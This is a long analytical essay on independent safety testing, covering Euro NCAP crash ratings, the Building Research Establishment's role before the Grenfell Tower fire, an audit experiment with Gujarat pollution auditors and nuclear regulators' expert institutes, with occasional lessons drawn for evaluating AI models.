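Hobbs and McDonough, in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* (1998), set out the original procedure. Euro NCAP picked the best-selling version of a model and usually bought two examples anonymously from ordinary dealers. Engineers crashed one into the offset barrier at 64 km/h, which is about as severe as a collision between two similar cars each travelling at 55 km/h. Accident studies suggested that this test would address just under half of the serious and fatal casualties in frontal crashes. For the pedestrian tests, engineers fired dummy heads and legs at the front of the other car.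 They then ran a 950 kg trolley into its driver's door at 50 km/h.

Instruments in the dummies recorded forces and movements that earlier research had linked to injury. A car earned four points for chest protection if the frontal crash compressed the driver dummy's chest by 22 mm or less, and none if the compression reached 50 mm. Where the data allowed, the programme set the threshold for full points at a 5% chance of the injury. From the third round of tests, the scale between the two thresholds was linear, so a compression of 36 mm, halfway between them, earned two points. Inspectors then looked for dangers that the dummy could not register, and took off a point if the chest had struck the steering wheel.

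Euro NCAP scored four body regions in each of the two crashes, for a maximum of 32 points, and a car needed about 24 for four stars, then the top rating. All regions had equal weight, so the foot counted as much as the head. Hobbs and McDonough defended this on the grounds that nobody would agree on the weights. They were probably right, but equal weighting meant that a car could earn a good rating while protecting the chest poorly. From the third round, Euro NCAP struck through the last star of any car whose dummy readings were in the worst band for a body region where injuries can be fatal.

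Euro NCAP then published the results so that car buyers could use them and manufacturers would compete for their custom. Company fleets use the ratings too. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history written largely by people from Euro NCAP and its member organisations, reports growing interest from fleet managers. A fleet manager can write a minimum rating into a purchasing policy and apply it to hundreds of cars at once.

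There is little evidence on how much buyers responded. The usual example is the Rover 100, whose passenger compartment collapsed in the first tests. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says that its sales fell sharply and Rover withdrew it about six months after the results came out. But this is only one car, and it had the worst result in its class. Manufacturers may have reacted as much to the prospect of bad publicity as to any loss of sales.

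### How the manufacturers responded

TRL presented the first seven results in February 1997. The Rover got one star, the Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault got two, and the Ford and Volkswagen got three. Matthew Avery, who has been involved with Euro NCAP from the start, recalls in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that manufacturers called the tests unfair and said no car could ever get four stars. In early meetings with the programme's engineers, industry representatives argued that the programme shouldn't exist.

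That July a Volvo S40 got four stars, which disproved the objection. Van Ratingen and colleagues treat the result as a sign of how fast manufacturers can improve, but Volvo could hardly have designed a car in five months. Better evidence that manufacturers responded is that many made optional safety equipment standard across the EU and privately told Hobbs and McDonough that four stars had become a design requirement for new models. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, which a new side-impact test had made possible. By 2018, according to Ward, 87% of cars sold in the EU had a rating and 79% achieved five stars.

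A more serious objection from the industry was that a heavy car has more energy to absorb at 64 km/h, so its designers might make the front stiffer, which would be worse for whoever it hit. Hobbs and McDonough replied that the barrier would also expose badly designed fronts, and expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, at least in the short term. Euro NCAP began counting the damage a car does to others only in its 2020 revision, as the British car guide Parkers reported.

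Protection for pedestrians improved much more slowly. Carmakers were reluctant to pay for redesigned front ends, and no car got four stars for pedestrian protection until the Citroën C6 in 2005, which had a bonnet that popped up on impact. Such designs stayed rare until 2009, when Euro NCAP made pedestrian safety part of a single overall rating and the EU passed a new regulation. We would expect this if ratings work by influencing customers, because the pedestrian isn't buying the car. A test that measures harm to people other than the buyer probably needs to be required by law or included in a rating that the seller can't earn without passing it.

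### Do the stars match real injuries?

The best-known study is by Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*. They used Swedish police reports on collisions between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. Simply counting injuries per model would be misleading, since some cars spend more time on fast roads or have more reckless drivers. Lie and Tingvall instead compared the two drivers in each collision, who had been through the same crash. If *A* is the number of collisions that injured both drivers, *B* the number that injured only the driver of the rated car, and *C* the number that injured only the other driver, the relative risk is

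*R* = (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*)

For severe and fatal injuries in three-star cars, *A* was 68, *B* was 59 and *C* was 140, so *R* was 127/208, or 0.61.

Some of that advantage comes from weight. In a collision the heavier car changes speed less, and the three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average, compared with 1,260 kg for the two-star cars. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each additional 100 kg changes the risk by 7% and adjusted the ratios accordingly.

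| Rating | Drivers severely or fatally injured in these cars | In the cars they hit | *R* | *R* with weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The study's main result is that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two or none. After adjusting for car weight, the gaps in the table range from 16% to 29%, so 30% is somewhat high. A straight line through the adjusted figures gives a reduction of 12% per star. The data don't support that much precision, because the four-star figure is based on 31 injured drivers and, from the counts alone, has a 95% range of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The evidence for a broader difference between high-rated and low-rated cars is much stronger. Lie and Tingvall found no clear difference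 for minor injuries.

Paired drivers can still differ in frailty, so if frail older people prefer one kind of car, that car will look more dangerous than it is. The ratio also has the other car's injuries in the denominator, so a car with a very stiff front could improve its score by hurting more people in the cars it hits. This is the industry's objection again, and correcting for weight does not deal with it. Lie and Tingvall acknowledged that companies that care about safety may simply do well in both tests and real crashes, and warned against using the stars to predict an individual model's record. Lie worked for the Swedish road administration, one of Euro NCAP's sponsors.

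Later Swedish data are much more plentiful. Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed about 202,000 two-car crashes from police reports and 58,000 injuries from emergency hospitals in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (2019). Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22% (±4 points) lower risk of serious or fatal injury, a 40% (±16 points) lower risk of death, and a 42% lower risk of permanent medical impairment.

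Here, the effect of a car's age is harder to separate from that of its star rating. The same study found that cars launched in 2015–18 had a 58% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than those launched in 1980–84. Newer cars tend to have more stars, but they also have better brakes, belts and steel that their makers might have adopted anyway. The tests for five stars were also harder in 2018 than in 2001.

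*Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010) found no significant link between ratings and deaths or severe injuries. It used 1,259 British cases that closely resembled the laboratory crash. This seems the fairest comparison, but it left few severe injuries to analyse. For severe head injuries, the odds in cars from a lower band were 0.6 times those in the top band, with a range from 0.2 to 1.7. The better-rated cars could therefore have been much more dangerous or substantially safer. The study is a reason to distrust fine distinctions between ratings, but it doesn't outweigh the Swedish results.

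Claims about the total number of lives saved are weaker. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* says the programme has helped save more than 78,000 lives. Ward credits the same number to the ratings and EU legislation together, and Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* describes it as an estimate of all car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015. The ratings and the new law came within two years of each other and used much the same tests, so nobody can say how many of those deaths Euro NCAP prevented.

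### Design to the test

A manufacturer that knows how a test works can raise a car's score without making it safer. Euro NCAP's engineers saw this almost immediately. In the frontal test, the dummy's knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, so manufacturers cleared those areas but often left hard brackets nearby, where a real driver's knees might hit. Some cars had what Hobbs and McDonough call "pelvis pushers", parts that could reduce the load on the dummy's chest in a side impact but might not protect a person in the same way.

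Inspectors examine the dashboard and deduct points for hazards anywhere a knee could reach. Since 2007, manufacturers that disagree have been able to use a separate sled test to show that the area is safe for people of different sizes, which puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the design best.

The more general answer is to keep changing the test. Euro NCAP typically updates its protocols every two years and publishes a roadmap for larger changes every five, according to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*. The original side test rarely involved a blow to the head, so in 2000 the programme added a sideways crash into a pole, which rewarded head-protecting airbags. Lie and Tingvall had urged Euro NCAP to pay attention to neck injuries, which police record as minor but can last for years. It published its first whiplash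 tests in 2008. In 2014 it added automatic emergency braking to the rating. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite pooled data from six countries in which low-speed versions cut rear-end crashes by 38%.

Manufacturers also sold the well-equipped version of a car in some countries and a cheaper one in others, mostly in central and eastern Europe. In 2007 Euro NCAP began to require that the equipment on which a rating was based be standard throughout the EU, and was fully enforcing this by 2012.

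Revising the tests makes ratings from different years incomparable, and manufacturers need enough notice to redesign their cars. The programme also relies on real accidents to show which injuries its tests miss. Two years between revisions works well for cars, which take years to develop, but a language model can be obsolete by then.

### Why it worked

Euro NCAP could buy its test cars in a showroom, so no manufacturer could refuse it access or prepare a special example, whereas evaluators of unreleased AI models need the developer's permission. It also measured physical quantities, such as millimetres of chest compression. Two laboratories can compare these measurements, and police and hospital records eventually show whether they predict injuries in real crashes. Crash data supplied by manufacturers generally agreed with Euro NCAP's.

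Competition gave manufacturers a reason to redesign their cars in response to the results. In a class with seven similar models, a company whose car earned three stars could advertise the rating, and a company whose car earned one could lose sales to it. Publication would have had much less effect if there had been only one manufacturer, or if several had all scored badly and kept quiet about it.

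Manufacturers could not veto publication. They could watch the crash, see the data and argue that something had gone wrong, but if Euro NCAP agreed to repeat the test, the second result replaced the first even if it was worse. Companies soon began paying for tests of their own cars. Depending on clients' fees would normally raise doubts about a laboratory's independence, but Euro NCAP still had to be satisfied that the car was an ordinary one, and it published the result whoever had paid.

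## The Building Research Establishment and the Grenfell Tower fire

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) tests building products, investigates fires and advises the British government on construction. The government founded it in 1921 and sold it in 1997. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The tower was clad in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, in front of combustible foam insulation.

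The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found many causes of the fire, including dishonest manufacturers and a government department that ignored warnings for decades. BRE had never tested the tower's combination of materials, but it had helped the makers of both brands of insulation used there through its fire tests. It had also seen panels like the tower's burn in 2001 and had not clearly told the government how dangerous they were.

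### How one laboratory came to hold every role

In April 1991 a fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool that had recently received new cladding under a government scheme. BRE investigated, and its report focused on the lack of cavity barriers, which stop fire from travelling up the gap behind cladding. It did not mention that the panels themselves could burn. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought that the investigators had probably misunderstood Class 0, the rating that official guidance then specified for tall buildings. Class 0 describes how the surface of a material behaves in two small laboratory tests, so a panel can achieve the rating and still contain a lot of combustible material.

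The government paid BRE to develop a larger test. In 1994 Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, set fire to ten cladding systems on a rig nine metres high. Eight of them used a plastic sheet with a Class 0 rating, and the flames often reached the top. Connolly concluded that small tests were an inadequate guide on their own. BRE turned his method into a written procedure, and in 2002 the British Standards Institution published it as BS 8414. BRE had taken the test from first experiments to national standard in eight years, which is a good record.

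BRE also wrote the pass criteria, in a document called BR 135. Its staff sat on British and European standards committees, sometimes on the government's behalf. It managed public consultations on Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in buildings, and drafted amendments to it. Brian Martin, a former building control officer, joined BRE in 1999 and spent about half his time on secondment to the department responsible for the guidance. In 2008 he moved there permanently and became the official who looked after the guidance day to day. When Grenfell Tower burned, BRE was still the only laboratory in Britain accredited to run the test.

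Each of these arrangements had a sensible reason, since the people who design a test usually understand it best. But together they left hardly anyone outside BRE with the experience to notice when it ran a test badly.

In December 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding should either be non-combustible or pass the full-scale test, but the department kept Class 0 in its guidance and mentioned the test as an alternative. A manufacturer whose panels had a Class 0 surface could therefore avoid the test. Makers of combustible foam insulation needed it and had the most to gain from it, because insulation on buildings over 18 metres high was supposed to be of limited combustibility unless the whole wall had passed.

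### How the test works

The client builds a corner at least eight metres high, with an opening at the bottom of the main wall. Technicians light a large stack of softwood in the opening, to imitate flames coming out of the window of a burning room. Sensors record the temperature 2.5 metres above the opening (level 1) and 5 metres above it (level 2), and the clock starts when a sensor at level 1 has stayed at 200°C or more for 30 seconds. If *T* is the temperature at any sensor at level 2 and *T*₀ is the temperature before the fire, the wall fails if

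*T* − *T*₀ > 600°C for at least 30 seconds

within the first 15 minutes. Some of these sensors are outside the cladding and others are inside its combustible layers. The wood burns for half an hour, and staff stop the test early if flames rise above the rig, in which case the wall cannot get a classification. There is no pass mark for pieces falling off.

Nobody could tell the Grenfell Tower Inquiry exactly why BRE had chosen these limits. Connolly vaguely remembered a calculation that flames climbing 2.5 metres in 15 minutes were not spreading unduly fast. The inquiry had the impression that the limits came from discussions and not from specific data. Euro NCAP's thresholds, by contrast, were based on injury research.

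A pass applies only to the exact wall that the client built. Insulation that survives behind a thick non-combustible panel may burn freely behind a plastic one, so a pass is weak evidence about the insulation by itself. The client also chooses what to build, so an insulation company could design a wall just to pass the test, with no intention of selling it.

### The panels that burned in 2001

After the parliamentary committee reported, the department paid BRE to find out what cladding was used on tall buildings and to burn typical examples of it. BRE sent out only 45 questionnaires and got 13 useful replies. One came from the engineering firm WS Atkins, which said that composite aluminium panels with combustible cores generally spread flames rapidly. Neither of the senior BRE scientists on the project could remember receiving this reply, and there is no evidence that anyone asked the firm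 for more information.

In 2001 BRE tested a wall with aluminium panels that had polyethylene cores. The temperature outside passed the limit within three minutes. At five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff put out the fire less than a minute later. Yet official guidance appeared to allow the panel on a building of any height because it had a Class 0 rating. BRE had picked eleven products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and this panel was one of only four that achieved the rating when BRE repeated the small tests.

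Sarah Colwell, who led the project, was shocked by the test fire. She and Debbie Smith, who supervised it, concluded that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. But in its September 2002 report, BRE listed the product as an "aluminium sheet". BRE noted that the product had a Class 0 rating and had done very badly in other tests, and said that the guidance might need further consideration.

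BRE expected the department to work out what the results meant, while Anthony Burd, the official who received them, expected BRE to explain their significance. Burd knew the wall had burned fast and fiercely, so the department cannot blame BRE's wording alone. He thought a general requirement in the building regulations already ruled out such panels, and the department neither withdrew Class 0 nor tried to find the buildings that had the panels. The results stayed unpublished until after the Grenfell fire.

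The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up in the department and thought that people had shelved the results and then forgotten them. That is believable, and it is a strong reason to publish test results, since architects, insurers and fire brigades would have had their own reasons to remember a wall that failed in three minutes. An institute that tests AI models for a ministry could repeat the mistake by delivering a table of scores without stating that the model is dangerous.

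### Kingspan and Celotex

Kingspan made K15, the foam insulation that dominated the market for tall buildings. The second volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* describes a 2004 discussion in which Colwell went beyond explaining the test and in effect advised the company how to pass it. A wall containing K15 passed in 2005. Kingspan changed the product the next year, and walls with the new version did so badly in tests in 2007 that company documents described a "raging inferno", according to Inside Housing's *Testing regulator wrote ‘damning’ report of BRE after Grenfell Inquiry revelations*.

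BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after the wood was out. At the company's insistence, BRE's written report said only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria. Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell K15 until October 2020. BRE's *Written Opening Submissions for Phase 2, Module 2* records that Kingspan asked for a formal classification of the 2005 wall in 2015, and that BRE issued one. The classification described the old wall correctly, but Kingspan had changed the insulation nine years earlier.

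Celotex wanted to break into Kingspan's market with a foam board that it later sold as RS5000. Its first test, in February 2014, failed. For the second, in May, it used 12 mm outer panels instead of 8 mm ones and added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, next to the level 2 sensors. It covered these boards with 8 mm panels so that the surface would look almost continuous. The wall passed, but BRE's report left out the magnesium oxide boards, and Celotex advertised RS5000 as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres.

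BRE told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry in 2020 that Celotex had not declared the boards to it. Phil Clark, who managed BRE's burn hall, also denied knowing about them. The inquiry did not believe him. Two Celotex employees said he knew, and the man who built the rig said nobody had hidden anything. The thinner panels were red, so they formed a visible band across the wall. The rig stood for 17 days after the test, and Celotex then asked Clark to make sure someone photographed the exact place where the boards were. His head camera also recorded him commenting on how a flame died down "now that the board is there".

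This evidence is circumstantial but strong, since a company trying to deceive the laboratory is unlikely to have asked for the photographs. Even Clark's account reflects badly on BRE, because if he did not know, its checks had missed a red stripe across an eight-metre wall and a delivery of panels in two different thicknesses.

An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a model with additional filters for testing and then releasing it without them. The test report would be misleading unless the evaluator had recorded exactly which version it examined. The evaluator can do this with little effort by keeping a digital fingerprint of the model and its settings, provided the developer gives it enough access.

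### Clients, managers and government contracts

The inquiry found no sign that Clark had anything to gain personally from a successful test. It blamed a gradual change at BRE, which had moved closer to its clients and wanted to help them solve their problems. The inquiry concluded that BRE "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests" (quoted in Housing Today, *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report*).

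The pressure on BRE seems to have come more from familiarity with regular customers and from attachment to its own standing than from financial dependence on clients. In July 2014, when an industry group invited Smith to discuss combustible insulation on tall buildings, she was alarmed by the threat to BRE's position as the leading adviser. The usual account of capture by paying clients does not fit this case well. No other British laboratory was accredited for the test, so Celotex and Kingspan needed BRE more than BRE needed either of them. BRE also had no shareholders demanding dividends, because it donates its profits to its owner, the BRE Trust, a charity that pays for research.

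Selling BRE probably made this worse, but some of the faults are older. BRE still belonged to the government when it misread the Knowsley Heights fire, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that its work on external walls was poor from 1991, six years before the sale.

Much of what went wrong in the burn hall was ordinary bad management. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Clark had received no training in independence or impartiality, and that no manager had ever discussed with him what counted as improper advice. BRE had forms for checking components, but staff did not normally use them. Staff were supposed to compare each rig with the client's drawings, but nobody had taught them to read architectural drawings. Sometimes the drawings arrived after the test. Clark used the drawings from February to draft the report on the May 2014 test.

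BRE maintained that the client was solely responsible for the design of the wall. Even so, it could have kept a list of what the client delivered. Keeping one would have cost little, and a laboratory funded entirely by the public could have neglected it just as easily.

The government's contracts did a different kind of damage by leaving BRE little time to write about each fire. From 1988 to 2017 the department paid BRE to study real fires and report whether the building regulations were working. From 2006 the budget stayed at about £100,000 a year and allowed 28 working days a year for monitoring the news and writing reports. BRE spent a quarter of that time writing. In a year when it reported on 204 fires, that came to about 15 minutes per fire. The next year it reported on 511, so the same allowance would have given each about six minutes.

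BRE missed important fires as a result. In 2010 a fire at Sudbury House, a tower in south London, spread up the cladding, and somebody posted a video of it online the same day. BRE wrote its summary from news reports and did not mention the cladding. The panels had polyethylene cores, and the building's owners replaced them after 2017.

In 2012 the department barred BRE from including policy recommendations in its reports unless officials asked for them. As far as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry could tell, they never did. David Crowder of BRE attributed the change to the government's wish to deregulate. Every final report from 2001 to 2015 included a standard paragraph saying that the findings had reaffirmed the overall effectiveness of the regulations. One of these reports covered a fire in Salford that had led officials to rewrite part of the guidance.

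The contracts are a fair excuse for BRE's thin investigations and for some of its silence after 2012, but not for the standard paragraph, because BRE could have said that six or fifteen minutes per fire was too little to support it. They also don't excuse the weak warning about polyethylene panels, which came ten years before the rule on policy advice.

When the inquiry reported in September 2024, The Construction Index asked BRE for a response. BRE welcomed the report, expressed sympathy for the bereaved, and promised to review the recommendations and work with the government on a new testing regime. It did not address any of the findings about its staff. In its earlier submissions, BRE had correctly pointed out that its classifications applied only to the walls it had tested, and that it had stated this in its reports. That is a good answer to the claim that BRE approved the cladding on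 Grenfell Tower, but it does not address the Celotex report, which misdescribed the wall BRE had tested.

### Why accreditation did not catch it

BRE ran its cladding tests under ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In 2012 UKAS criticised BRE's internal audits and said that it would not renew the accreditation unless BRE showed that managers were in control. BRE satisfied UKAS at the next visit. In 2014 and again in 2015, assessors found that audits were running late. In 2015 they also found that BRE had not investigated the extent of some faulty work.

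The Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised UKAS for treating each of these as a separate fault for BRE to correct instead of asking why audits kept failing. UKAS also relied heavily on what laboratories told it. It planned to watch a cladding test every year from 2011 to 2016 but watched only one, in 2016, two years after Celotex's test. On that visit it found that BRE had no formal written record of its procedure for the test.

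In November 2020 Inside Housing reported that Kingspan had withdrawn its 2005 test. UKAS, BRE's accreditor, noticed the article four months later and sent an assessor, John Leadbeater. He reported weaknesses that might justify partly or fully suspending BRE's accreditation if he found them again. BRE complained. UKAS then issued a milder version of the report, which opened by praising the competence of BRE's staff, without showing it to Leadbeater beforehand. It later withdrew both versions because a routine assessment was due. Leadbeater carried out that assessment in the summer of 2021 and made numerous adverse findings.

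Leadbeater's first review found no evidence that BRE had performed the Kingspan tests incorrectly, but he was working mainly from records. Comparing a test report with the drawings would not reveal a component that both left out.

UKAS also had little power. It could suspend or withdraw accreditation but could not fine a laboratory or order it to change, and accreditation was voluntary. Suspending BRE would have left Britain with no accredited laboratory for the test. The inquiry does not say that this influenced UKAS, but it must have made a threat of suspension difficult to carry out. For the same reason, governments that hope to rely on accredited AI evaluators should want several.

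### An experiment with pollution auditors

Large factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this conflict of interest with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They applied the remedy to 233 randomly chosen factories and compared them over two years with 240 that kept the old system.

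In the first group, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory could not reward a friendly one. Engineers from independent colleges later repeated about a fifth of the measurements, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when 59% did, and a suspicious number of readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports did not simply come from a few bad auditors.

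In response, the factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is better evidence than anything in BRE's history, because the factories that got the new rules were chosen at random. But they got all the rules together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the central pool from the effects of randomly assigning auditors or repeating checks.

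The repeat checks are easy to underestimate. If an auditor files *k* false readings, and engineers repeat a random fifth of all readings, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.8^*k*

or 67% for five false readings and 89% for ten. This assumes that a repeat measurement always exposes a false one, which is generous. Even so, the auditors faced a much greater risk of exposure than BRE did with one witnessed test in the nine years from 2008 to 2016.

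BRE's cladding tests had none of these protections. The manufacturer paid BRE directly, and nobody repeated the result. Random assignment was impossible with a single laboratory. Repeating a test would have been expensive because it means building and burning another wall, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney the following week. Sending an outsider to inspect a random sample of rigs before the tests would be cheaper. In May 2014, an inspector could have found the problem just by asking about the red panels.

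The Gujarat rules would not have helped with the 2001 results. A government department paid for that work, so no manufacturer could influence BRE through fees, yet BRE still failed to give a clear warning. A central pool addresses a laboratory's temptation to please the company it is testing, but it does not make the laboratory speak plainly to the government, and may make this harder if the government controls the pool.

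### What Britain has changed

Britain's clearest reforms concern materials. The government has banned metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the external walls of buildings of any height. On buildings over 18 metres, the materials in external walls must now meet one of the top two European fire classes, A1 or A2, so foam manufacturers have little reason to seek a pass in the BS 8414 test for those buildings. Restricting materials is cruder than testing each wall, but it gives manufacturers much less to manipulate.

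Changes to testing have been smaller. Before the fire, consultants could use results from a few tests to argue on paper that a different wall would also pass. BRE sold this service too. A British standard that took effect in September 2019, BS 9414, now limits such arguments. UKAS has amended its contracts to make clear that certifiers must tell it about serious errors, and says it has changed its procedures for assessing laboratories. The UK has had a national regulator for construction products since 2021.

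The inquiry went much further, recommending a single construction regulator that would also take over the testing and certification of products. The Construction Index described this as state certification and remarked that BRE might once have been equipped to do it. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but not to let it test and certify products, arguing that this would give the regulator its own conflict of interest. That worry is reasonable, given that BRE wrote the test, set the pass mark and sold the service. But none of these measures stops a manufacturer from choosing and paying the laboratory that tests its product.

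## Expert institutes that serve nuclear regulators

A technical and scientific support organisation (TSO) does safety research and gives a nuclear regulator expert assessments to base its decisions on. The Building Research Establishment had a similar role in British fire safety, but nobody had settled whether its scientists or the officials who paid them should explain what a bad test result meant. Countries with nuclear power have thought harder about this, though they still disagree about whether the experts should work inside the regulator. Germany keeps them in a separate company. Japan moved them into the regulator in 2014, and France did the same in January 2025.

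### How a regulator uses its experts

Suppose a power company wants to run a reactor at higher output. It calculates that if a cooling pipe broke, the metal tubes around the fuel would reach 1,100°C, below the limit of 1,200°C. The regulator asks its TSO to check. The institute's engineers run their own computer model, which has been compared with experiments, and get 1,130°C, give or take 100. They report that the tubes could exceed the limit and that most of the uncertainty comes from one poorly understood effect. The regulator can then refuse, allow a smaller increase or tell the company to pay for more experiments.

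A technical and scientific support organization (TSO) needs its own models, laboratories and research, because rerunning the company's software would repeat any mistakes in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guide, *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, notes a common view that maintaining expertise takes a TSO as much effort as advising the regulator. It therefore calls for a stable budget that covers research and training as well as the work the regulator requests.

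According to the guide, some TSOs are part of the regulator, as in the United States, Canada and Japan. Others are separate legal bodies with a formal link to the regulator, as in Germany, Finland and South Korea. Either way, the regulator remains responsible for its licensing decisions, even when it follows its experts' advice.

### Independence from industry and from the regulator

A TSO should be independent of the companies whose plants it assesses. This is difficult in a small field, where companies may want to hire the same people who are qualified to judge their reactors. Under the IAEA guide, a TSO that works for both the regulator and a company may not use the same analyses, people, equipment or software for both. For example, a TSO that reviews a new plant for the regulator may not help the applicant get its licence in any way. In practice, the rules on equipment and software are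 often relaxed, because there may be only one reliable test rig or model. The guide then allows shared tools if different people use them independently.

ETSON (2013), the network of European technical safety organisations, also forbids experts to assess work they took part in. It wants institutes to be able to suspend an assessment that comes under commercial or other pressure.

In comments on the IAEA's *Draft Safety Guide DS429* (2011), British reviewers argued that regulators should identify and manage conflicts of interest instead of looking for advisers who have none. This is realistic, since an expert with no ties to industry may have little experience of real plants. But it assumes that the regulator knows enough to notice slanted advice, which may not be true of a regulator with few experts of its own.

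The IAEA guide recommends that a TSO be managed independently, without the regulator's full control, so that it can choose its own research and look for problems nobody has asked about. The guide also accepts internal TSOs, and says they are likely to have fewer conflicts of interest because they usually serve only the regulator. It is written from the TSOs' perspective throughout, so its support for scientific independence is unsurprising. Still, a separate institute can contradict the regulator more easily, while an internal unit has less reason to please industry.

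The guide's advice on disagreements is useful under either arrangement. A TSO should record differing opinions and gaps in knowledge but still state a conclusion. BRE's 2002 report on its cladding tests lacked a clear conclusion.

### Germany's GRS

Germany's main TSO is the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit company that works mainly under contracts from federal ministries. The federal government owns about 46% of it, the technical inspection associations (TÜVs) own about the same, and the states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own the rest. GRS advises the federal environment ministry and develops computer models of reactor accidents.

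State governments license and inspect individual plants, and they usually hire a TÜV for the detailed checks. The federal ministry can therefore ask GRS for a second opinion on a problem that a TÜV has already examined. This opinion is less independent than it looks because the TÜVs partly own GRS, but it is still a safeguard that Britain's fire tests lacked.

Contracts usefully require the ministry to write down what it wants to know, but they also let it decide what GRS doesn't examine. BRE's contracts for studying fires had the same weakness, even though BRE had no profit-seeking shareholders.

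A contract-funded institute can also lose expertise when policy changes. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but it still has to dismantle old plants and dispose of their waste, and some of its neighbours still run reactors. For decades, it will need people who understand reactor accidents. If the ministries order less research on accidents, those people will find other jobs, and rebuilding the group later would be slow.

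### Japan's JNES and the Fukushima inquiry

The Japanese government set up the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) in 2003 to support its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down.

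An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It found that the power companies had captured their regulators, partly because the companies knew much more than the regulators did. A regulator that doesn't understand a plant has to ask its owner whether a risk is real and what it would cost to reduce. The owner can argue for delay, and the regulator cannot tell whether the argument is good. In the early 1990s, for instance, safety officials decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the companies to help write the justification.

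The commission directed this criticism mainly at NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that oversaw NISA's work. The criticism is not evidence that companies had distorted JNES's analyses, and the power-loss episode happened about a decade before JNES was founded.

In 2006 NISA and JNES ran a study group on flooding, where TEPCO reported that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could knock out all power. The parliamentary commission concluded that both NISA and TEPCO had known about this danger since then. JNES had helped to identify the risk, but this made no difference because NISA, which had the power to order TEPCO to protect the plant, did not do so.

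In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. The authority absorbed JNES, the expert institute that had supported NISA, in March 2014. The merger put several hundred specialists among the people who write rules and issue licences, which was a sensible response to a regulator that knew too little. But NISA could already call on JNES, so a lack of experts cannot fully explain its failure. Japan also gave the new authority stronger legal powers and more independent leadership, and these changes probably mattered at least as much as the merger.

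### The French merger

France began from a much better position, with a regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), and a separate public institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN). IRSN did research and assessed safety cases, and ASN made the decisions. IRSN dates from 2001 and ASN in its independent form from 2006, according to the merged authority's annual report (ASNR, 2026). At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, one speaker said this system worked well and cited favourable reports from the national audit court and the body that evaluates French research.

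The French government's plan to merge the nuclear regulator, ASN, with its expert institute, IRSN, came as a surprise in February 2023, as a committee chairman remarked in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2023). Parliament rejected a first attempt that spring. In July its science office, which had inspired the system of two separate bodies, recommended a single authority, and a law merging them followed in May 2024.

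The main argument for the merger was speed. France plans six large reactors, with authorisation decrees due between 2027 and 2031, and the regulator must also assess a deep store for radioactive waste, small reactors and longer lives for existing plants. Under the old system, ASN put a question to IRSN, waited for an opinion and then studied it. Colleagues in one organisation can settle some of these questions in a meeting. The IAEA guide adds that a regulator with internal experts needs no tenders or contracts, but this is a smaller gain in France, where IRSN was already the regulator's designated expert.

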